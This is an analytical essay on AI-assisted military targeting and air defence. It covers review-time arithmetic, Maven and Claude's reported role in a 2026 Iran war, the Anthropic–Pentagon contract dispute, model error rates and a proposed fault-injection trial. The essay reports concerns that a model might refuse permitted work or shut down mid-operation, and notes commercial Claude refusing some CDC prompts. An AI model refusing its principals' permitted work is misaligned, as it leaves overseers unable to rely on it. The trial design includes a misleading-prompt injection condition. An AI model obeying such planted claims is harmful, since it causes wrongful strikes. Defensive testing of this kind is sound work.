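Choosing buildings to bomb seldom involves the same physical deadline, but people can run out of time simply because there are too many targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if *k* teams work around the clock on *N* targets, each target gets

1,440 × *k* / *N* minutes.

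With 1,000 targets to cover in 24 hours, one team has 1.4 minutes for each, and ten teams sharing the work have 14. Keeping ten teams at their desks for the full 24 hours takes 30 teams on eight-hour shifts.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 targets are actually civilian, and a reviewer who examines a record for *t* minutes has a probability of 1 − e^(−*t*/10) of finding such an error. After ten minutes, that probability is 63 percent.

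| Teams at work | Minutes per target | Errors found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 43 | 9.9 |

The detection rates are invented and apply only if reviewers seriously question every record. If reviewers seriously question only half of the wrong records, ten teams will find about four errors instead of nearly eight.

Giving every target the same amount of time is also inefficient. In the earlier example, the automated check against public listings flagged 58 targets, eight of which were actually civilian. Ten teams could spend two hours on each flagged target and still have almost eight minutes for each of the others. But teams have less time per target when many arrive at once. If 300 targets arrive in the first hour and commanders want answers within that hour, the same ten teams have two minutes for each.

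None of this shows how long anyone spent reviewing the school in Minab. Planners could have checked the building long before the war, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, so the time available for review may have mattered little.

### When faster machines give people more time

Supporters of military AI can reply that a machine that does routine work quickly leaves people more time to think. This is true when something outside the system sets the deadline. If a missile will arrive in 60 seconds, software that takes 40 seconds to classify it leaves the crew 20 seconds, while software that takes 5 leaves them 55. The TADMUS displays helped in a similar way, by letting officers recognise critical tracks while they still had more options.

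A faster answer helps only if it is about as reliable as the slower one. A classifier that decides after 5 seconds has seen less of the object's path than one that decides after 40, so *e* may rise as the crew gains time. The crew also needs new information to check the label against. If the link to headquarters is down and their own screens show nothing new, they may spend the extra seconds looking at the same wrong label.

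For fixed targets, commanders largely choose the pace, and the time that AI saves can easily go into striking more of them. Suppose a team working around the clock spends 50 minutes preparing each target and 10 minutes reviewing it, completing 24 a day. AI cuts the preparation to 2 minutes. If the team keeps to 24 targets, it can review each for 58 minutes, nearly six times as long as before. If it keeps the review at 10 minutes, it can complete 120 targets, and about five times as many errors will get through, assuming the AI prepares targets as accurately as people did. If commanders want 1,000 targets a day, the team won't have enough time to prepare them all, even without any review.

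An opponent's faster systems can also cancel out the time saved. If both sides use such systems to find and attack each other's launchers, each has less time before the other fires, and a commander who waits for a second opinion runs a greater risk. The argument for acting quickly is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for decades, because a planner can usually spend two hours checking whether it is a school.

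## Multimodal models in defence and security today

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day. Senior officials said they had relied on the Maven Smart System to pick out the most important ones. Maven now handles several steps that older systems kept separate, from combining sensor reports to suggesting a weapon.

### What Maven combines

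The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. Palantir has since greatly expanded it. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. Commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this. They can now select a target on one screen, and Maven suggests which unit should attack it, with which weapon and from which direction.

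A single picture saves time, but it can hide disagreement between systems. An officer who compares two systems may notice that one shows a missile launcher where the other shows a lorry. If the software has already selected one identification, the officer sees only that one. How often this happens depends on how easily users can open the evidence behind a symbol, and in the remarks Klare reports, Stanley doesn't say how easy that is.

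Air Force Times reports that in March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made Maven a "program of record" and told all the services to adopt it by September.

### Claude's part in the Iran war

Maven uses computer vision to process images. In late 2024 it also gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of what Claude did in the war differ considerably.

Official statements about the military's use of AI are vague. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March that "advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift through vast amounts of data in seconds, and the military insisted that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. A federal appeals court order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), confirms that the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Two days before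 the Iran war, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses.

*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", among other things. Albergotti describes a more limited role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents and passed the results to Maven. Klare writes that the combined system could list targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes.

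| Step | Official statements | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Maven does this | The same |
| Labelling objects in images | Project Maven began with computer vision for this | The same |
| Reading documents | AI tools sift large amounts of data | Claude scanned and summarised them |
| Listing and ranking targets | Maven helped identify the most important | Claude ranked them or helped generate the lists |
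| Choosing a weapon and a unit | Maven suggests options | The same |
| Deciding to strike | People decide | People decide, perhaps with too little time |

Much of the disagreement may come from the phrase "target identification", which can mean recognising a launcher in a photograph or searching thousands of reports for places that might be worth attacking. The press accounts fit the second meaning better. None of them describes Claude labelling an object in an image, so the best-supported view is that it summarised, listed and ranked while other software and people did the labelling. Anthropic cannot confirm or rule this out because it cannot see what military users ask the model.

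Ranking still gives a model power, because it determines which targets people look at first. A ranking can also go wrong even when every fact in the records is correct. Suppose a headquarters is worth 10 points to the attacker and a radar station is worth 7, but the headquarters label is only 60 percent likely to be right and the radar label is 99 percent likely. The headquarters ranks first by importance, but the radar station ranks first by expected value, at 6.9 points to 6, even before counting the harm of hitting the wrong building. A model that ranks by strategic importance alone will place important targets high on the list even when their labels are doubtful.

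The system has since stopped using Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying in September that Maven had switched to other models "months ago" and that about 90 percent of classified work had moved. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not affected operations.

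Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. These claims about preference and speed come from an official in the middle of a lawsuit with Anthropic, and they don't show which model makes fewer mistakes. He also wanted several suppliers so that the Pentagon would not depend on one that fell behind. That is sensible, but using the models to check each other is a different aim, and it would work only to the extent that their errors differ.

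Most military users use these models in a much more ordinary setting, the Pentagon's general-purpose portal, GenAI.mil. The portal added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official complained that it could not build agents or read an inbox, and said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home.

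### Other armed forces

Ukraine uses AI closer to the moment of attack, in drones that can lock on to a target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker the newspaper spoke to leave the final decision to a person. Matviyuk still wants more autonomy, which he thinks works well in large offensives against targets in the open.

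NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army said it did not use AI to identify militants and the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Lavender reportedly scored personal data and was not a language model. In 2024, Chinese researchers with military ties described adapting Meta's open Llama model to answer questions about military intelligence, but their paper doesn't show that any unit used it. None of these accounts shows a language model identifying a target on its own.

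### Reliability and authority

Claude left Maven because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

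Anthropic's main argument on autonomous weapons was reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a person. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but said it had not accepted. His public statement gives no error rates, so outsiders must take the claim largely on trust. Anthropic's argument for the surveillance restriction was mainly about civil liberties.

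The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News reported. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate dispute was therefore over who could rule out those uses.

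Neither side's best argument refutes the other's. The decision to fire depends on how likely a label is to be right and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Anthropic knows a good deal about how reliable the labels are from testing its own model, though it would know more if it could observe the model's performance on classified data. Weighing the harms is a military and political judgment that a company has no special claim to make. A commander has every right to set the threshold for firing, but can still set it badly if nobody has measured the error rate.

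The Pentagon also objected on practical grounds. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement could not have worked in engagements like those in earlier sections, some of which lasted less than a minute. The judge in California found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations.

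Supporters of autonomy have a stronger case where an enemy jams the link between a weapon and its operator, because a weapon that needs permission then becomes useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts this but points out that with the link jammed, nobody can recall an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target.

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Pentagon feared Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Part of its evidence was that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the model's use in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

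The courts have so far disagreed:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation | Upheld the other, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It cannot access or shut down a model already in use | It shapes each new version through training |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it objected to the refusal of a contract term |

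The two findings about interference are compatible because a deployed model does not change, but the Pentagon will want newer ones. The appeals court wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought it was never meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could shut down during an operation.

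That worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the military used a different version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, which should reveal frequent refusals but could miss rare ones.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that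 favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case depends on procurement law and the Constitution, so it is unlikely to settle whether a model can be trusted to choose targets.

### How well models see

A model can score very well on easy visual questions and still be less consistent than that score suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model answers 97 percent of such questions correctly on a single try. A tester then asks each question five times and counts it as correct only if all five answers are right.

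The new score would show what kind of errors the model makes. If it always failed on the same 3 percent of questions, its score would stay at 97 percent. If its errors fell at random, its score would drop to

0.97⁵ ≈ 86 percent.

A real model would probably score somewhere in between. Any drop would mean at least some of the errors vary between tries, so a tester who sees the model read an image correctly once can't assume it will do so again.

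The choice of questions also affects the score. Testers may underestimate how well models do on ordinary pictures if they keep only questions that some model has already got wrong. Testing on everyday photographs may overestimate how well models would do on military images, because training data contains many everyday photographs but few infrared images or radar images of camouflaged vehicles. A person without training would not find these military images easy either.

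The public figures for military imagery are a few years old, and they are poor. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. The newspaper gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, and they presumably did worse as well. If their errors were independent of Maven's, then in cases where exactly one of the two was right, it was the analyst

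0.84 × 0.40 / (0.84 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.16) ≈ 78 percent

of the time. An analyst with those figures should usually have overruled the machine. Maven was still worth having, because it could search far more footage than the analysts had time to watch.

A targeting program in a 2021 Air Force experiment failed more dangerously, because it was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. An operator who trusted that figure would have overestimated the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 27, at 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data. In a similar example from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ.

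Both military figures come from specialised vision software that predates current language models. Those models learn from a far wider range of images, so they may cope better with an unfamiliar landscape. To find out, testers would have to give the models and trained analysts the same satellite, infrared and radar images, including some taken in bad weather, and count each group's errors.

An enemy will also try to make the images misleading, using camouflage and decoys, which are far older than AI, or jamming and tampering with training data. Testers choose how often hard cases appear in a benchmark, but in a war, an opponent who discovers what a model misreads can produce more of it. Even an accurate average from a realistic test may therefore be too optimistic.

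### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Schools and other public places use AI to watch for weapons, and the people who review its alerts seldom have military training. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student holding an empty bag of crisps. The school district's security staff looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old before they found the bag.

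The system used computer vision, not a language model, and its mistake was an ordinary false alarm. Human reviewers overruled it within minutes, but their correction did not reach the principal, who acted on the original "gun" label. Similarly, the F-14 label stayed on the airliner's track after a second query had returned only a civil code. The company that makes the detector said the process had worked as intended because people had quickly checked the image. That is true of the company's part of the process, but the check did not help the student.

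Better reviewers would solve only part of this problem. Suppose a group of schools receives 500 false alerts a year, reviewers cancel 99 percent of them, and one cancellation in 100 fails to reach the person who calls the police. The reviewers' mistakes send the police to 5 harmless students, and the lost cancellations send them to about 5 more. Perfect reviewers would prevent only about half of these visits. If nobody called the police until a reviewer confirmed the alert, a lost message would leave the police at the station instead of sending them to a harmless student. However, waiting for the review would also delay the response to a real gun.

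## What safe deployment would require

Anyone can check whether a school follows the rule that nobody calls the police until a reviewer confirms an alert. Requirements for military systems should be just as easy to check. "Keep a human in the loop" does not meet that standard, because a human was in the loop each time someone fired at the Tornado, Flight 655 and PS752.

### What the display should show

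The crew of the *Gettysburg* saw tracks without valid IFF replies and did not know that the IFF was failing. The planners of the Minab strike used a label that was years out of date. A display should therefore show which inputs support each label, how old each input is and when it last passed a check. These extra figures are useless if nobody reads them, so testers need to do more than confirm that they are on the screen. They can switch off an input without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice.

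The system should show when its inputs disagree. Suppose an aircraft has a 10 percent chance of being hostile. One source then reports evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of hostility, and another reports evidence with a ratio of 1/50. The combined score stays at 10 percent, as it would if neither source had found anything, so it hides the conflict. But evidence that strong is seldom misleading, so one of the sources may well be broken, and someone should find out which.

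Flagging contradictions between sensor feeds has limits as a safeguard. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy in the same direction. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his own account every input agreed, so the software would have needed another input that contradicted them, such as the positions of his own men.

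### Thresholds and the option to decline

Patriot's criteria in Iraq were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and nobody had adapted them to the local threat. A unit should set its alarm threshold for the place where it is operating, using the local share of real threats and the relative harm of each kind of error. It should record both estimates, with a name and a date, so that an auditor can check whether they changed when the unit moved. These estimates will be rough, but a threshold inherited from another war also depends on estimates, which nobody can see.

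A model should also be able to decline to answer. Let *C*_f be the cost of calling a harmless object hostile, *C*_m the cost of calling a hostile one harmless, and *C*_a the cost of declining, which is mostly lost time. If *p* is the probability that the object is hostile, declining is the cheapest choice when

*C*_a / *C*_m < *p* < 1 − *C*_a / *C*_f.

If the penalty is 100 for a false alarm, 200 for a miss and 10 for declining to judge, the model should decline whenever *p*, the probability that the object is a threat, is between 5 and 90 percent. If a deadline raises the penalty for declining to 50, the range narrows to between 25 and 50 percent, and above a penalty of about 67 the model should never decline. A model should therefore decline often when the object is a building and seldom when it may be an incoming missile.

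The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, and faulty inputs can upset calibration. Testers should report both the error rate among the answers a model gives and the share of cases it declines, because a model that always declines makes no errors. Orders must also specify what the crew does when it gets no answer, as happened in Tehran, where the operator heard nothing from his headquarters and fired.

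A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the model, as radars and satellites do from each other in early warning. So testers should count how often the check and the model are wrong about the same object.

### Practice and time

Crews need practice at holding fire. Before the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, congressional auditors examined the Navy's tests of Aegis and found that crews could work out roughly when a simulated attack would come and from which direction (Ding, *Machine Failing*, 2024). Such a test shows whether a crew can hit a threat it expects. Exercises should also include unannounced false labels, and score crews on how many false labels they reject and how many true ones they accept. But crews who train with far too many false labels may learn to doubt the true ones.

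Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The rule is meant to stop operators from approving engagements by reflex, but five seconds seems far too short. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the operator in Tehran took 43 seconds, so both engagements would have met the standard. The exemption would also cover much of air defence.

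It would be better to measure the minimum review time by planting errors in a sample of cases, varying the time available and finding the shortest time in which reviewers catch, say, 80 percent of them. With the invented detection curve used earlier for target records, that time is about 16 minutes per building, so ten teams working around the clock could review about 900 buildings a day. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern. A measured minimum would show when targeting has become too fast for people to check. If reviewers have less time than that, the armed force should not count their review as a safeguard, and should have to justify the strike on the model's own error rate.

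### A trial that injects faults

To find out whether any of these measures prevents wrongful shots, testers have to damage the inputs on purpose and see what the model and the operator do together, a method engineers call fault injection. They cannot tell from the model's accuracy alone.

One workable trial would have 100 trained operators each judge 100 simulated aircraft over about two hours, with a model's label on the screen. Software prepares five versions of each aircraft's track. The first is intact, the second has lost its IFF reply, and the third comes with last month's flight schedule. In the fourth, two aircraft exchange track numbers halfway through. In the fifth, the model's prompt includes a statement that an attack has begun and a request to confirm that this aircraft is the attacker. Operators have 60 seconds for half of the aircraft and 20 for the rest. They can fire, hold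 fire or spend ten seconds on another check. Each operator sees only one version of each aircraft, and nobody tells them which tracks contain faults.

Wrong labels are rare, so testers first run the model without operators on perhaps 100,000 recorded tracks. Software can easily add the faults, and this run measures how often the model errs in each condition. Testers then pick errors at random from the run and include enough of them in the operators' trial to make one label in ten wrong. This provides 1,000 wrong labels, or 50 false alarms and 50 misses for each combination of fault and time limit.

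The joint error in each condition is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that operators leave uncorrected. Testers calculate it separately for false alarms and misses. They also count how often operators overrule correct labels, and how long they take to report each fault. With 60 seconds available, the results for false alarms might look like this (the numbers are invented):

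| Fault | Model calls a harmless aircraft hostile | Operators correct the error | Wrongful shots per 100 harmless aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 70% | 0.6 |
| IFF reply removed | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Old flight schedule | 8% | 25% | 6 |
| Swapped track numbers | 20% | 60% | 8 |
| Misleading prompt | 15% | 20% | 12 |

A developer who tested only the model would work on swapped tracks first, although misleading prompts lead to more wrongful shots. With a shorter time limit, swapped tracks can lead to more. If operators have 20 seconds and correct only 10 percent of the errors from each fault, swapped tracks cause 18 wrongful shots per 100 harmless aircraft and misleading prompts cause 13.5.

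The same trial can test a safeguard. For example, half of the operators could see "IFF receiver down" beside tracks with no recorded IFF reply. If those operators correct no more errors than the others, the indicator has failed, even if its designers thought it was clear.

Fifty errors per condition is still a small sample. If operators correct 30 of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be from 46 to 72 percent. Operators probably also correct a larger share of errors in the trial than they would in service, because frequent wrong labels keep them alert. Faults can coincide, as they did on the *Gettysburg*, so testers should include some combinations from real incidents. To estimate the risk in service, testers also need accurate maintenance reports that show how often each fault occurs.

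### Why known faults stay in service

A trial is useful only if someone acts on the results. According to the military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the problem or covered it in the crews' training.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, blames accidents on the way armed forces buy software. An older explanation, normal accidents theory, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little slack between one failure and the next. Another, high reliability theory, holds that an organisation can prevent them if it defers to experienced operators and learns from its failures. Ding objects that both concentrate on what happens once a system is in service. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements,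 a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

His best evidence comes from the *Vincennes*, because an engineer had anticipated the problem. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, who worked for the contractor RCA and had served on warships in Vietnam, argued unsuccessfully for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the software specification with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown never mentions RCA.

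Ding also criticises Aegis for reassigning track numbers without alerting anyone. This was a design flaw, but the timing makes it a weak explanation for the shootdown.

The Tornado case fits Ding's theory well because testers already knew of the hazard, although the aircraft's failed transponder had nothing to do with Patriot's software. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks in the F/A-18 case fit normal accidents theory better, because developers would have struggled to foresee how nearby radars would interact. He may be conceding too much, since the Army could have discovered the problem by testing several radars side by side.

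His third accident is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship's touch-screen controls left the crew confused about which station was steering, and the team that modernised the controls had not consulted the Navy's human-factors experts. But the crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, as high reliability theory would predict.

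For contrast, Ding looks at Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with constant user feedback. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its flight-planning tool had trouble handling the number of flights, and the team put in fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. The fault was also easier to report, because users notice at once when a program won't load, whereas a wrong identity label looks just like a correct one.

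These cases show that poor software development can create a hazard and leave it in place for years. They don't show that poor development explains accidents better than complexity or organisational culture does, because Ding compares three accidents with one success and does not look at waterfall-built systems that worked. Patriot itself worked well against Iraqi missiles in 2003. Among more recent incidents, the unlinked databases behind the Minab strike fit Ding's theory, but the unreported IFF faults on the *Gettysburg* were at least as much a failure of the organisation.

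Short development cycles would also create more work for testers of AI models, who would have to repeat the fault trial after every update. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Faster updates would address part of Ding's complaint, but only if operators help shape them. He warns that the Pentagon tends to promote such methods for efficiency rather than safety.

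### What current rules demand

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Both must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September, so the 2023 text may have been replaced.

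| Requirement | What the 2023 text demands |
|---|---|
| Source, age and health of each input | "Transparent feedback on system status" and data sources that staff can audit, but nothing on the age of data |
| Visible disagreements | Nothing specific |
| Local alarm thresholds | Monitoring, and new tests when conditions change, but no limit on false alarms |
| Option to decline | The weapon must stop or consult the operator if it cannot stay within the intended time and area |
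| Second check that fails differently | Nothing |
| Training on false alarms | Training on the system's limitations in realistic conditions |
| Minimum review time | Nothing |
| Joint error of operator and software | Realistic testing, but no such measure |

The Directive is stronger on testing than its critics sometimes suggest. It requires tests against an enemy who adapts, and developers must retest after software changes. It also makes an official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so numerical thresholds may exist outside the public text.

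Its central phrase is very hard to test, however. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the standard has no agreed definition and that American diplomats have described the vagueness as deliberate. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes similar allied wording in a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and in NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship under missile attack can't follow the same procedure as a planner choosing buildings. But a tester cannot fail a system for lacking an appropriate level of judgment until someone has defined that level for the task.

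People also misdescribe the rule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed defence official as saying that under the Directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this, and it sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that attack without an operator in the loop. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment, but the White House's order in June to update the Directive suggests that the Directive was still in force.

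Autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects are exempt from this approval, though not from testing. Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify for the exemption in their defensive roles, so the approval requirement would not cover the kind of system behind several of the worst cases.

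The larger gap is that the Directive applies only to weapons. A program that only draws up a target list might fall outside it, even though one wrong entry can lead to the destruction of a school. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system. A bill that the Office of Senator Coons (2026) published in June would classify both AI capabilities and weapons by the human judgment they require, and would require the Pentagon to keep a way to switch them off. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has also endorsed putting "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would make the phrase harder for a defence secretary to withdraw, but it would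 not make the phrase easier to test.

The White House memorandum also called for standard test methods by early October. It defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", which fault injection measures. Some of the methods may be classified, so outsiders may not learn whether they cover operators as well as software. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers document a system's known failure modes before they can win a contract. Such a document might have drawn the buyer's attention to Patriot's confusion of aircraft with missiles in time to fix it.

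### The case for deploying anyway

Delay can also kill people. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot failed to intercept it because a timing error in its software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Ding recounts that specialists had already written a correction but had not prioritized it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. The Pentagon also argues against delay in countering drones, with a spokesperson rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

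This is a good argument for correcting faults quickly but a weaker one for skipping tests. A test that kept the computer running for days could have revealed the danger at Dhahran. The Directive already allows a waiver of the senior review when the military need is urgent.

Stricter thresholds cause more misses. Suppose a change cuts false alarms from 1 percent of harmless aircraft to 0.2 percent but raises misses from 2 percent of attackers to 10 percent. Among 10,000 harmless aircraft and 10 attackers, it prevents 80 false alarms and adds 0.8 misses. In a raid with 100 of each, it prevents 0.8 false alarms and adds 8 misses. A stricter setting that is right over a friendly airfield in the morning could be disastrous there during a raid that night, so crews need a safe way to change it.

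Rivals may not wait for tests. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator, even where jamming cuts its radio link. An army that tests for longer could be at a disadvantage against one that accepts more errors, particularly where few civilians or friendly forces are nearby. In crowded airspace, though, a system that its own side can't trust may be of little use, as when commanders restricted Patriot after it shot down a second friendly aircraft.

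The hardest objection to answer is that a well-tested model may make fewer mistakes than an unaided crew. Human crews made many of the errors in the cases above, and a model that halved them would save lives even if its remaining mistakes looked absurd. Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but thinks they may work in structured airspace because objects there are easier to tell apart. The record of air defence gives less reason for confidence than he suggests.

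To settle the question, testers would have to test crews without the model, the model alone, and crews with the model on the same aircraft, with the same time limits and faults. The unaided crews should have modern displays, since outperforming crews using the *Vincennes*'s screens would prove little. Testers would then weight false alarms and misses by the harm each does and by how often harmless and hostile aircraft appear in the field.

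Suppose the weighted harm per 1,000 aircraft is 5 for the crew and 2 for the model when every input works, but 12 for the crew and 40 for the model when an input is faulty. If a share *f* of the aircraft involve a fault, the model does less harm when

2(1 − *f*) + 40*f* < 5(1 − *f*) + 12*f*,

which is true when *f* is below about 10 percent. A test with perfect inputs would show the model doing less than half as much harm as the crew, yet a captain whose IFF failed one day in five would be better off without it. A crew with the model might do better than either, or worse than both if it accepted the model's errors and overruled its correct answers. Neither the TADMUS experiments nor the aircraft-identification surveys compared all three, so they cannot show which would do the least harm.
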